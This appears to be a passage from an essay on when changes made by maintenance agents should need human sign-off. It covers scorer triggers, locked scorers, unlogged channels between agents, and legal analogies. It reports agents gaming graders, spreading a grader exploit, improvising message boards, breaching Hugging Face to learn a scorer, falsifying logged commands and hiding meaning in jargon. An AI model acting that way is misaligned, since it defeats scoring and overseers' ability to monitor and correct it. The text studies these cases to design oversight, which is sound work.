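A trigger for scoring has to cover the scorer, the decision that follows from the score, and the evidence behind it:

> A change needs sign-off if it could alter the score the same work would receive, or the decision to accept or reject it. This includes changes to tests, test data, weights, thresholds, judge prompts, judge models, the code that runs them, and any record of the work that a grader reads.

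The words "the same work" distinguish improving the service from relaxing the scoring standard. If the maintenance agent improves the drafting agent's prompt and the replies get better, the work has changed and the revision can go ahead. A person needs to review the revision if scores rise while the replies stay the same.

**Test data.** An agent can raise the average score without editing the scorer. If it drops the difficult Portuguese tickets from the test set, the score rises but customers don't get better replies, so this change should wait for sign-off. A company that draws a fresh sample of tickets every week can approve the sampling method once and require sign-off again only when someone changes the method.

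**Ordinary tests** are harder to handle because programmers add and edit them all the time. If a revision must pass every test, a new test can only make acceptance stricter, so it can reasonably be added without sign-off. (This doesn't hold if results are averaged, because a very easy test raises the average.) Edits and deletions can let a bad revision through, but many are routine, such as updating a test after someone renames a function. If they all needed sign-off, the approver would again get forty requests a morning. The company could protect a small set of tests for the behaviour it cares most about and let agents maintain the rest, but the unprotected tests would then be weak evidence that a revision is good.

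Lowering the pass mark from 70 to 60 doesn't change any scores, but the service then sends replies it used to hold back. The trigger therefore covers the decision to send a reply as well as the score.

A small edit to the judge's prompt, such as changing "reject replies that omit a step" to "prefer complete replies", may let hundreds of incomplete replies through. Edits to the drafting agent's prompt are outside this trigger because they change the replies rather than how they are scored. If the drafting agent and the judge share a style guide, edits to the guide should wait for sign-off because they affect both. Changing the judge model can also change the scoring. The provider may replace the model without notice, so the company should ask for a fixed version where the provider offers one.

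**Logs that a grader reads.** The speed score uses each ticket's closing time. A revision that closes tickets automatically after a day of silence would improve that score without helping anyone sooner. It needs sign-off because it changes a record that the grader reads, even though it may also be a useful product feature. The reviewer will probably not spot the connection unaided, so static analysis should trace which code affects a score.

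A bug fix in a grader meets the trigger if it changes the scores of existing replies, however good the reason for it. Suppose a text-encoding error makes the judge mark down every reply containing an accented letter. Fixing the error changes those scores, so the fix needs sign-off. Exempting bug fixes would be a mistake, because anyone who wants to loosen a grader can call the change a bug fix. The agent attaches a list of the replies whose scores changed, and if they all contain accented letters, the approver can agree in a few minutes. If other scores changed too, the change did more than fix the encoding error.

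### Locking the scorer instead

Some developers would rather not rely on an approver, and argue that agents should have no means of changing a scorer that matters this much. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent built this way, which searches for new results in mathematics, computing and astronomy. The agent may propose edits to its own prompts, tools, skills and working methods, but it cannot write to the kernel, which holds the scorers, the private test data, the budget and the rules for accepting edits. The kernel rejects any self-edit that changes even one byte of its files.

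The kernel also records the agent's tool calls itself and never relies on the agent's account of what it ran. This deals with the weakness in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where the agent's own program wrote the evidence.

Ganesan did not remove people altogether. If a self-edit raises the system's score by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the kernel holds it for human review, since so large a gain may mean that something has gone wrong. New evaluators normally stay inactive until a person approves them. In the system's autonomous mode, where an agent writes the evaluator, three automated checks take the place of that approval:

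- The kernel runs the evaluator on cases with known answers.
- A separate agent tries to construct invalid solutions that the evaluator will accept, and the kernel tests each one.
- After the search, another agent checks the final result without seeing the evaluator.

The evaluator goes into use after the first two checks, and the final check comes only when the search is over. A bad evaluator can therefore steer the whole search before the final check can catch it.

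The evidence for this design is mixed and fairly small. One person ran the system over several days, without repeated trials or a comparison version that lacked the lock. Ganesan saw no attempt to read the hidden data or escape the sandbox, but he did not search the records systematically for one. Only one self-edit went through the full test. It raised the score on one set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 and made no difference on the other. The kernel rejected it because it doubled the cost. The gain was too small to test the rule about gains above 0.3.

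Despite the lock, agents gamed the scorers four times, usually within a single round of the search. One task was to build the smallest possible neural network that adds two ten-digit numbers, scored by its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a network). The agents had a design with five parameters. They then rewrote four of them as fixed constants in the program and claimed a network with one. They did not need to edit the scorer, because it did not count such constants as parameters. The agents mentioned the problem when asked about review risks, and a stricter count restored the total to five.

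In another task, agents searched measurements of starlight for new planets and similar objects, and a program scored their claims. The agents found that the program gave credit for glitches in the data. Ganesan made the program stricter, and the score for the same list of claims fell from 94.5 points to 30.5. If a lock on the program had kept out Ganesan as well as the agents, the score would have stayed at 94.5.

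The automated checks had one clear success, in the first autonomous run, when the second agent discovered that the task cited a record of 215 although the public record was already 223. Otherwise, the system would have claimed to have discovered a solution that other people had already published.

They also had one clear failure. In the second run, the task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The agent that wrote the task reversed the ends of the scoring range. A poor solution with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. All the checks missed this. No agent found a solution with 179 comparisons, so no record was lost, but the system would not have reported one. The checks established that the evaluator accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but did not test whether it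 ranked better solutions higher. Comparing the scores of two known solutions would have revealed the error.

Ganesan himself made the same mistake on a chip-design task, but he noticed it before the search began. This is not strong evidence that people are better at this than software.

A lock prevents an agent from changing the scorer, but scorers contain errors that someone has to be able to correct. Gong and colleagues point out that a fixed bias can repeatedly favour unsafe updates. A sensible arrangement for the ticket service is to keep the weights, the protected tests and the code that records closing times where the maintenance agent can't write to them. The agent can still propose a change, which a person approves or refuses after seeing all four scores. The lock also makes the trigger easier to detect, because any request to alter a locked file meets its condition.

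The company should be careful about using the 0.3 threshold in place of that approval. The ticket service's rise from 60 to 75 is a gain of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the revision would have gone through without anyone looking at it.

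## Unlogged channels between AI systems as a trigger

The last part of the ticket service's revision was the unrecorded queue, which lets the sorting agent leave the drafting agent notes such as "angry customer, keep it short". The queue contacts no outside host and changes no scores, so neither the dependency trigger nor the scoring trigger would stop it. It is an unlogged AI-to-AI channel because one AI system's output reaches another without a record that people can read.

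AI agents can message each other directly, either through a tool that their developers provide or under an agent protocol, a shared format that lets agents find and address each other. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes training its frontier models to start subagents, give them parts of a task and exchange information with them through an official collaboration tool. Agents can also communicate without addressing anyone, as when one writes to a shared file, a memory store or a queue and another reads it later. A public website works the same way if agents can post to it.

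The path that is easiest to overlook is ordinary processing, where one model's output is the next model's input. If a sorting agent labels a ticket "urgent", a drafting agent may write a different reply because of it, even though people don't usually think of the label as a message.

### What a log has to hold

Suppose a customer complains in June that the service refused a refund in March, and an engineer wants to know why. A useful log entry would show that the sorting agent (the sender) told the drafting agent (the receiver) at 14:02 on 9 March (the time) that "this customer has already had a refund" (the content), while both were handling ticket 5512 (the task). If the note was false, the engineer has found the cause and can look for other replies that relied on the same agent's notes. She needs the receiver to tell which replies the note affected, and the task to tell which of that afternoon's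 notes concerned this customer.

Surapani and colleagues describe a fuller record for each tool use. It includes the chain of people and agents who authorized the action, the limits of the permission, and evidence of where the content came from. Evidence of origin is useful for messages too, because agents repeat what they read. The false note about the refund, for example, may have started as a line in somebody else's ticket.

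### The case for the trigger

A reviewer who checks each agent only against its own rules can miss a breach that arises from what the agents do together. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of a financial institution that must keep its advisers' confidential knowledge of deals separate from its trading. An advisory agent reads data on a pending deal, which it is allowed to do, and then delegates a task to a trading agent. The trading agent's reply may contain information related to the deal, and the advisory agent then holds that information alongside the restricted data. Neither agent has broken a rule on its own, so only someone who can see the steps of both will notice the breach. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but the example is convincing.

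The other argument is that nobody can investigate an exchange that left no record. Jack Clark's *Import AI 472* summarises a Google DeepMind experiment that shows how much a record helps. In it, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems, using a bulletin board, direct messages and a shared library of accepted solutions. After about an hour they had solved 37. Then one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through the library and later through messages, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

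The researchers could identify the agent that started it and trace how the trick spread. Of the agents, 9% exploited the flaw readily, 5% exploited it after hesitating, 24% objected and 62% never noticed. But the record didn't stop the cheating. Several agents reported it through a feedback channel, but nobody was watching that channel at the time.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must break in through that flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. But the agents could install software from a shared package store, and some began leaving each other messages there.

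Two staff members of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

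The trouble began with tasks that were accidentally impossible because the flaw they named didn't allow a break-in. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents stuck on them looked for a way to pass off failure as success, and within hours they could produce the required proof without breaking in. But they expected the scorer to also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw.

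METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and secondarily to find answers. OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR's reading is more persuasive, since an agent that considers its task impossible has little use for an answer key. OpenAI had never switched on the check that worried the agents, so the proof they already had would probably have been enough.

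The board also changed what individual agents did. Of 533 agents active on it before the attack, over 90% soon took part, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. While it was active, one agent issued roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the group information about the scorer. Anyone who looked only at such an agent's result would have seen just a failed task.

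OpenAI had earlier warnings. It says agents had been leaving each other notes in the package store since 12 May, and that an internal team saw some of this around 26 May. On 27 June, staff traced unusual network activity to an evaluation whose agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run could continue. OpenAI rebuilt the store on 6 July after an outage, and the agents had a new board two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood that the board existed or what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these events as several warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

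METR was not fully independent of OpenAI. OpenAI chose which dates were covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits. It states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

### The German message board

Clark's newsletter also covered a separate case, on a German wiki. The primary account is a report published on 4 September 2026 by independent researchers whom Fortune (2026) calls the Nightingale collective. Two of them, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, shared it with Reuters before publication.

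The researchers found about 18,000 posts on DseWiki, a largely dormant site for programmers, from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. In the passages Clark quotes, the researchers say the agents seem to have had a task that involved looking things up on the web, with permission to read the internet but not to write to it. The agents asked each other for answers, pooled results and shared advice on getting round their restrictions. According to the technology site tbreak's account of the report, the agents first managed to post on 24 May, and activity rose sharply in June.

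The researchers say that OpenAI found out about the activity and that the posts dropped off a day later. The public learned of it only because outsiders went looking in late August. OpenAI told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. It has since acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident" and says it is working out when to disclose such cases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers kept finding more sites where agents had gathered.

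The outside researchers had much less to work with than METR, which had about 1,300 transcripts and could trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them. The public wiki preserved what the agents wrote but did not reliably show who sent a post, who read it or what task it served. The posts carried 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), but the agents chose the names themselves, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how many agents there were. The task is also uncertain, since Ars Technica thought it was probably a test of hacking ability, while the researchers described it as a web search task.

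### Channels that agents improvise

The maintenance agent wrote code to create the ticket service's queue, so a sign-off trigger for code changes could stop it. That trigger would not have stopped anything on 8 July, because neither message board was created by a code change. One was a package store that OpenAI's engineers had set up to supply software, and the other was a German wiki that belonged to someone else.

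An approver might have reduced the risk earlier, when OpenAI first connected its agents to the store. METR notes that the store did not keep different users' activity separate, so agents could see signs of each other before they had exchanged any messages. An approver who asked whether agents could see each other's activity would have found this out, though she could not have checked every wiki on the internet the same way.

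Detecting improvised channels therefore requires people or software to watch the agents while they run. OpenAI is extending its automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to training and testing. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew the details of the incident. In June the staff who saw the message board let the run continue, so an earlier alarm may help less than the rules OpenAI also plans on which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

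Clark suggests giving agents a good official channel, since they seem inclined to improvise one otherwise. But OpenAI believes that training with the official collaboration tool taught its models that cooperation is useful, and that they then cooperated even where they had no such tool. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind rose sharply. Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI has reported a test of whether agents with an official channel avoid other channels. An official channel is still worth building because its traffic leaves a record, but a company shouldn't assume that its agents will use only that channel.

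### A draft, tried on awkward cases

For the channels that people do build, the shortest rule would be "any new unlogged channel between AI systems needs sign-off". It leaves engineers to argue about what counts as a channel and what counts as a log. A fuller version settles more of this:

> A change needs sign-off if, once it takes effect, one AI system's output could reach another without an adequate record. An adequate record lists the sender, receiver, time, content and task of each message, and the AI systems cannot alter it. For a year after each exchange, a person who did not build the channel can find the exchange in the record and understand it.

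The rule looks at the system after the change, so it also covers a revision that switches off logging on an old channel.

The wording includes "cannot alter it" because agents may try to alter the record. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which an agent had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. These were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning concerned the automated scorer rather than human readers. Even so, the ticket company should keep its logging software, like the code that records closing times, out of the agents' reach.

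Suppose the ticket agents keep finished translations in a shared cache, so that the company doesn't pay for the same sentence twice. Under the short rule, most engineers would let the cache through because nobody designed it for messages. Under the fuller rule, it needs an adequate record or sign-off because one agent's output reaches another. But "could reach" also describes every database and shared folder, so applying the rule literally would stop a large share of all revisions. The company can avoid this by listing each shared store in the approved baseline, with the record it keeps and the systems that may write to it and read from it. A change to a listed store then needs sign-off only if it adds a writer or reader or weakens the record. Alternatively, the company can give each agent its own cache, which removes the channel but means translating some sentences more than once.

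A log that the company deletes after a day does not satisfy the rule, because problems can take much longer to discover. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after the main board began. On the German wiki, outsiders discovered the first successful post about three months after it appeared. A one-day log would have lost the beginning of both incidents. A year is a somewhat arbitrary period, but it allows for discoveries that take months.

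Encryption is acceptable, and a good idea for customers' messages, as long as a named person holds the key. That person should occasionally open an old entry to check that they still can. If the agents encrypt their own messages and nobody else has the key, the stored messages don't count as a record under the rule.

A record that is too long for people to read is a harder problem. At 30 seconds each, 70,000 messages would take one person almost 15 working weeks. The transcripts were even harder to review, since most were very long and many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents and used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the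 two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it.

The rule would accept such a log as long as a person can find and follow any single exchange. That seems right, because a searchable record that is too long to read in full is much better than none. An approver also can't know in advance how long the record will be, since that depends on how much the agents write after the change takes effect. The company can set a limit on traffic and have software alert someone when the agents exceed it.

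The last case is a log that is complete but that people can't understand. Many messages on the OpenAI board were long strings of capitals, abbreviations and private terms. METR first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on its third visit that the word referred to an agent. Two models could also exchange lists of numbers instead of words, which people couldn't understand however patiently they read. To test for this, the ticket company could give 20 log entries to an engineer who didn't build the channel, ask her what each message told the receiver to do, and treat the log as inadequate if she can't say.

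### Approval or compulsory logging

Instead of requiring approval for unlogged channels, a company could require every channel to keep an adequate record. Engineers would know what was allowed without asking anyone. Software could do much of the enforcement, for instance by checking the code to confirm that each message passes through a logger. The rule would also avoid the risk that a mistaken approval of an unlogged channel never comes to light. An approver who is wrong about the translation service can look later at what it sent, but an unlogged channel leaves no record for her to check.

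Cost is seldom a good reason for an exception. If the ticket service handles 10,000 tickets a day, with five internal messages of two kilobytes for each ticket, it produces 100 megabytes a day, or about 37 gigabytes a year, which is less than many phones hold. At four bytes a token, 30,000 agents that each wrote ten million tokens would produce only about 1.2 terabytes of plain text. Reading the record costs far more than keeping it, as METR's use of credits shows.

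Privacy is a better reason. A year of messages between the ticket agents is a second copy of whatever customers typed, and anyone who breaks into the log gets all of it. The company could log the ticket's number instead of its text, but the entry would lose its content if the customer had the ticket deleted. It could also keep the content for 60 days and the other four items for a year. Sixty days would have covered the 11 days in the OpenAI case, but not the three months on the German wiki. For some messages, such as those about a customer's health, the company may reasonably decide to store no content.

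Someone other than the agent that wants the channel should make that decision. It is probably best to log every channel by default and require sign-off for any that isn't fully logged. Requests would then be rare, and the approver could ask what the company gains by not keeping the record and how else it would detect problems. The ticket service's queue may never need her sign-off, because the maintenance agent can connect it to the company's existing logger, and it would then no longer meet the trigger.

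## The difficulty of precise wording and the case for judging changes by their consequences

The three triggers would stop each part of the "Support for more languages" revision, unless the agent connects its queue to the logger. But they would miss other changes that matter. For example, the maintenance agent might tidy an old administration page and delete the button that pauses all outgoing mail, because nobody has pressed it for a year. This change needs no sign-off, because the service contacts no new host, scores its replies as before and opens no channel between agents. The company would discover that the button was gone only when it next needed to pause the mail.

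### What goes wrong with lists

The company could add "changes that remove a safety control" to its list, and AWS's tiers do include changes to guardrails. But somebody has to think of each entry beforehand. Most lists are both what lawyers call under-inclusive, missing cases their writers would have wanted to catch, and over-inclusive, catching harmless ones.

Suppose the company's mail provider makes a harmless move to a new web address. The provider, the permission and the mail stay the same, but the change waits for human sign-off because the new host isn't in the approved baseline. The company could narrow the wording to "a host run by a new company", but it would then have to find out who runs every host, and it would miss a new service from a familiar provider.

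Lists also give people a reason to split a large change into small ones when a trigger depends on an amount. Under Ganesan's threshold of 0.3, for example, two self-edits worth 0.2 each would escape human review. An agent that submits its work in small pieces will avoid review this way without intending to. Splitting doesn't get around every trigger, since a new host needs sign-off however small the revision that adds it.

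Finally, lists go out of date. A list written in January 2025, before the number of MCP tools grew rapidly, could reasonably have included software libraries and web services but left out tool servers.

### Approvals that nobody adds up

A list can also fail when every trigger works. Over a year, the ticket company might approve these changes:

- The drafting agent can look up a customer's past orders, so that its replies are accurate.
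- Replies can carry attachments, so that customers can get copies of their invoices.
- The service can reply to any address given in a ticket, because many people write from work and want the answer at home.

Suppose a person signed off on each of these three ordinary features. Together they let a stranger who knows a customer's name write in, ask for all that customer's invoices and receive them at any address the stranger chooses. Nobody approved that result, because the approver saw only three reasonable requests, several months apart.

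She could compare each new capability with those already in the baseline. If the baseline has 20 capabilities, a new one creates 20 new pairs, which is manageable. But the invoice problem arises from a combination of three capabilities, and adding one capability to the baseline creates 190 new sets of three. Nearly all of them are harmless, and she can't tell from the list which ones aren't.

### Can approved tools add up to something new?

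Roitman's (2026) textbook on building agents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, seems to offer a way to avoid this difficulty. The book describes agents that write their own skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, tools and knowledge. When an agent has no suitable skill for a task, it drafts one, tests it in an isolated environment and stores it for later. Roitman warns of "capability creep", in which an agent writes a skill beyond its intended scope, such as a customer service agent creating a "send bulk email" skill. One proposed safeguard is to limit the tools from which the agent can build skills. Roitman argues that an agent confined to its approved tools "cannot synthesize capabilities that exceed its original scope".

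The bulk email skill is a counterexample. The ticket service already has an approved tool that emails a customer and another that reads the ticket database, which contains every customer's address. A skill that reads all the addresses and calls the mail tool once for each sends bulk email using only approved tools. The dependency trigger doesn't stop it either, because the baseline already covers the mail connection.

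Whether Roitman's claim is true depends on what "scope" means. If it means the resources an agent can reach, the claim is close to right. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software on which self-modifying agents run, relies on this narrower version. Activating a skill there doesn't give the agent permission to use the files, command line or outside tools that the skill calls for. Code the agent writes for itself can reach the rest of the system only through a single entry point, where the usual permission checks apply. This is valuable because a new skill can't expand the agent's access. But the ticket service already had permission to send mail. If "scope" means what the designers intended, the claim is false, because they intended one reply for each ticket.

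Kaptein and colleagues explain the gap in more general terms. They argue that violations such as data theft, which takes a reading step and a sending step, are properties of sequences of actions. Ordinary access control can't see this. They write it as a function that returns 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise:

π(*A*, τ) = 0 if τ is in Allowed(*A*), and 1 if it is not

Here *A* is the agent and τ is the type of action it proposes. The formula does not depend on what the agent did earlier. The proposed replacement is π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ), where *P* is the path of steps so far, *s* is the proposed action with its contents, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organization's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break a particular policy, and software computes it before the action takes place.

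One of their sample policies scores an outgoing message by taking the sensitivity rating of the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far and dividing it by the maximum rating. If the ticket company rates order histories 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, an email sent after the agent reads someone's order history scores 0.8. The same email scores 0 if the agent has read nothing sensitive. This policy would flag the stranger's request for invoices, but also every honest customer's request. To distinguish them, someone at the company would have to think of adding a policy that checks whether the address belongs to the customer.

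Another sample policy scores longer tasks higher, up to a set maximum. It would catch a skill that sends 10,000 emails in one task, but perhaps not one that adds 20 emails to each of 500 tasks. Kaptein and colleagues list this kind of gradual drift as an open problem, because each step can stay below the threshold while the total ends up far from what people accepted.

At least two of the paper's three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that is developing a product of this kind, but the argument about sequences doesn't depend on the product. The argument also casts doubt on Roitman's advice to treat combinations of existing skills as safe and allow them by default. The invoice example suggests that much of the danger comes from combining skills. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026), a paper on agents that revise the software around their own models, agrees with *Agent libOS* that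 creating a capability should not confer authority, but it lists checking combined behaviour as an open problem.

### The case for judging effects

If a change that looks harmless can complete a harmful combination, there is a case for dropping the list of triggers and asking what each change could lead to. Customers don't want strangers to be able to get their invoices, whether through a new service, an old one or a skill that an agent wrote overnight. The form of a change matters only as a way to predict its effect, and it is often unreliable.

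This argument is stronger for agents, because an agent that meets an obstacle may look for another route. Kaptein and colleagues note that restrictions can push agents onto paths that nobody anticipated. If a new translation service has to wait two days for approval, the maintenance agent might email the tickets to a freelance translator, since the mail connection is already approved. The customers' text leaves the company either way, so a standard based on whether the text could reach someone new covers both routes.

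A standard based on consequences would also not require sign-off when the mail provider changes its address. It should last longer than a list, because the harms people care about change more slowly than software does.

Judges and legal scholars have long argued about this choice. *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927) concerned a driver killed by a train at a crossing. Justice Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure that no train is near must stop and get out to look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, parked boxcars had blocked a truck driver's view. Justice Cardozo pointed out that getting out could have been dangerous, and might have been useless because a train could arrive while the driver was walking back to his truck. The court returned to asking whether the driver had taken reasonable care.

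Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) defines the two terms in a way that many legal scholars use. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, lawmakers decide what is allowed before people act. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides afterwards. Rules take more work to write, and standards take more work to apply. Kaplow concluded that rules tend to suit common conduct that is similar from case to case, while standards tend to suit rare or varied conduct.

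On that reasoning, a company with 30,000 changes a day should prefer rules to standards. If a list of rules takes 200 hours to write and saves five minutes of thought on each change, it makes up for the writing time after 2,400 changes, or about two hours. But AI has made standards much easier to apply. Anthropic's classifier already sorts changes by risk, without a person having to spend five minutes thinking about each one.

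Kaplow's comparison doesn't remove one difference between a court's job and an approver's. A court usually applies the standard of reasonable care to an accident that has already happened, while an approver has to judge effects that haven't happened yet, and the description of the change may come from the agent requesting it.

### How three regimes word the test

Regulators have faced a version of this problem for decades, because they need a test for whether a maker's change to an approved product requires new approval.

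The EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to undergo a new conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law, after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes that the provider "pre-determined" and documented at the original assessment do not count. The provider first judges whether a change is substantial and, for many high-risk systems, also carries out the assessment itself, although national authorities can later disagree.

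In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues expected the duties for high-risk systems to apply from that August. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). There is therefore no enforcement record to show how strictly regulators will read "substantial". The Act leaves the term open to interpretation and instructs the European Commission to write guidelines on it.

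The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long required makers of many medical devices to submit a new application for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". That wording is awkward for AI software, which makers may want to retrain often. In December 2022, Congress therefore let the agency approve a *predetermined change control plan*. In its final guidance on such plans for AI, issued in December 2024, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

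This resembles the ceiling on permissions that Zhang and Zhang propose, because in both cases people approve a range of future changes at once. The FDA decides what goes into the plan, but the manufacturer decides whether a particular change falls within it. The system is in use, although little evidence is available about how often manufacturers get that decision wrong.

**The US nuclear rule**, 10 CFR 50.59, has a much longer record. A reactor's operator can change its plant without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change requires no amendment to the technical specifications in its licence and meets none of the eight criteria in the government's online text, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. Four criteria cover changes that would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or consequences of an accident, or in the likelihood or consequences of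 an equipment malfunction. Two cover changes that could create a different type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result, from any in the plant's safety report. Another covers changes to the design limits for the barriers that hold in radioactive material.

The remaining criterion is similar to the scoring trigger. An operator needs approval to depart from the evaluation method its safety analysis relies on, so it can't make a riskier plant look safe by choosing a more generous calculation. It may change the method without approval if the results are conservative or essentially the same. The rule as a whole combines standards about effects with a short list of things that need approval in their own right.

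The wording caused arguments from the start. While the NRC was rewriting the rule in 1999, its staff recommended the phrase "more than a minimal increase" (NRC, 1999). An NRC advisory committee worried that the criterion on methods would introduce a "zero increase" constraint and asked for "a minimal departure" instead, but the word "minimal" does not appear in that criterion today.

The operator applies the criteria itself. It must record why each change needed no amendment and send the NRC a brief description of its changes at least every 24 months. The best-known dispute over this arrangement concerns San Onofre, a plant in California. Southern California Edison began replacing the steam generators in its two working units in 2009 and 2010, using 50.59 to do so without prior approval. In January 2012 a tube leaked, and one unit shut down rapidly. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked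 San Onofre steam generator problem*, both units had premature wear, which the NRC blamed on vibration from design modifications. The plant closed permanently in 2013.

The environmental group Friends of the Earth had already argued, in a June 2012 petition that the NRC later summarised, that the replacement broke the rule. Similar questions from Congress and public interest groups led to an inquiry and the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). A former senior NRC official told the inquiry that the company should have asked for an amendment and, according to Utility Dive, thought the review might have uncovered the basic flaw in the design. That is one person's opinion in hindsight, and the NRC's reviewers might have missed the flaw. The case still shows that an operator can apply the test to a major component, conclude that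 it needs no permission and face serious disagreement only after the component has failed.

The rule also lets small increases in risk add up. It treats the safety report as including the changes the operator has made under the rule since the last update, so on a plain reading the operator compares each new change with the plant as it now stands. The regulation gives no number for "minimal", but if it meant 5%, ten successive increases of 5% would raise the frequency of an accident by 63% (1.05¹⁰ − 1) without any single change needing approval.

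All eight criteria were in force on 9 July 2026. On 1 July, the NRC had proposed 17 changes to reactor licensing. According to Power Magazine, these would affect several parts of the regulations, including the part that contains 50.59.

A software company can't simply copy the nuclear test. A reactor operator can apply "more than a minimal increase" because its safety report already analyses the possible accidents. The ticket company has no such report, so it has nothing to measure an increase against.

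### Meta's risk review

Meta's problem is closer to the ticket company's, because Meta has to sort many software changes. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report based on internal documents, describes the company's plan to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before it went out to billions of users. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then verify for itself that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but the product team would decide whether to request a review.

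Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed that it was considering automated reviews in areas that don't sound low-risk, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to put privacy first. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

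The company rejected this account. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said people write down in advance the parts of a decision that don't need discussion, and software then applies them. Anything the software flags, and any area the automation doesn't cover, goes to a person.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If a person writes a rule and software later applies it to a product, one can fairly call the decision either human or automated. The more important difference is who sends an unusual case to a human reviewer. In NPR's account the product team does, while in Sherman's the software does, at least for the issues it flags.

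In March 2026, Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, described the finished programme in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. Protti put the number of reviews at tens of thousands a year and wrote that AI makes a first pass in most cases. Experts double-check the result for accuracy and spend more of their time on "novel and high-impact cases".

Protti doesn't explain how Meta decides that a case is novel. The test could be a written list, a model's judgement or the product team's answer on its questionnaire, and these would produce very different results. Meta told NPR that it audits the automated decisions on projects that no person assesses, but Protti gives no audit results and doesn't say what share of cases a person decides. If Meta carried out 30,000 reviews a year and automated 90% of them, people would handle 3,000. A somewhat narrower definition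 of "novel" could halve that number without anyone outside the company knowing.

### Who decides whether a change counts

People who favour lists mainly object that a standard lets the party that wants a change decide whether the change counts, and they can point to San Onofre and Meta as examples. At San Onofre, Southern California Edison judged that its own steam generators needed no amendment. Meta's product teams, if NPR is right, judge whether their own projects are risky enough for a human reviewer. Even an honest team with a launch date will find it easy to believe that an increase in risk is minimal. In the ticket service, the party that wants the change is the maintenance agent, which can produce a fluent argument for any revision in seconds.

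Lists need interpretation too. The agent could argue that a host isn't really new, or that an edit to a test is only a correction. But an auditor can check whether a host is in the baseline, whereas she would have to redo the analysis to dispute a claim that an effect is "minimal".

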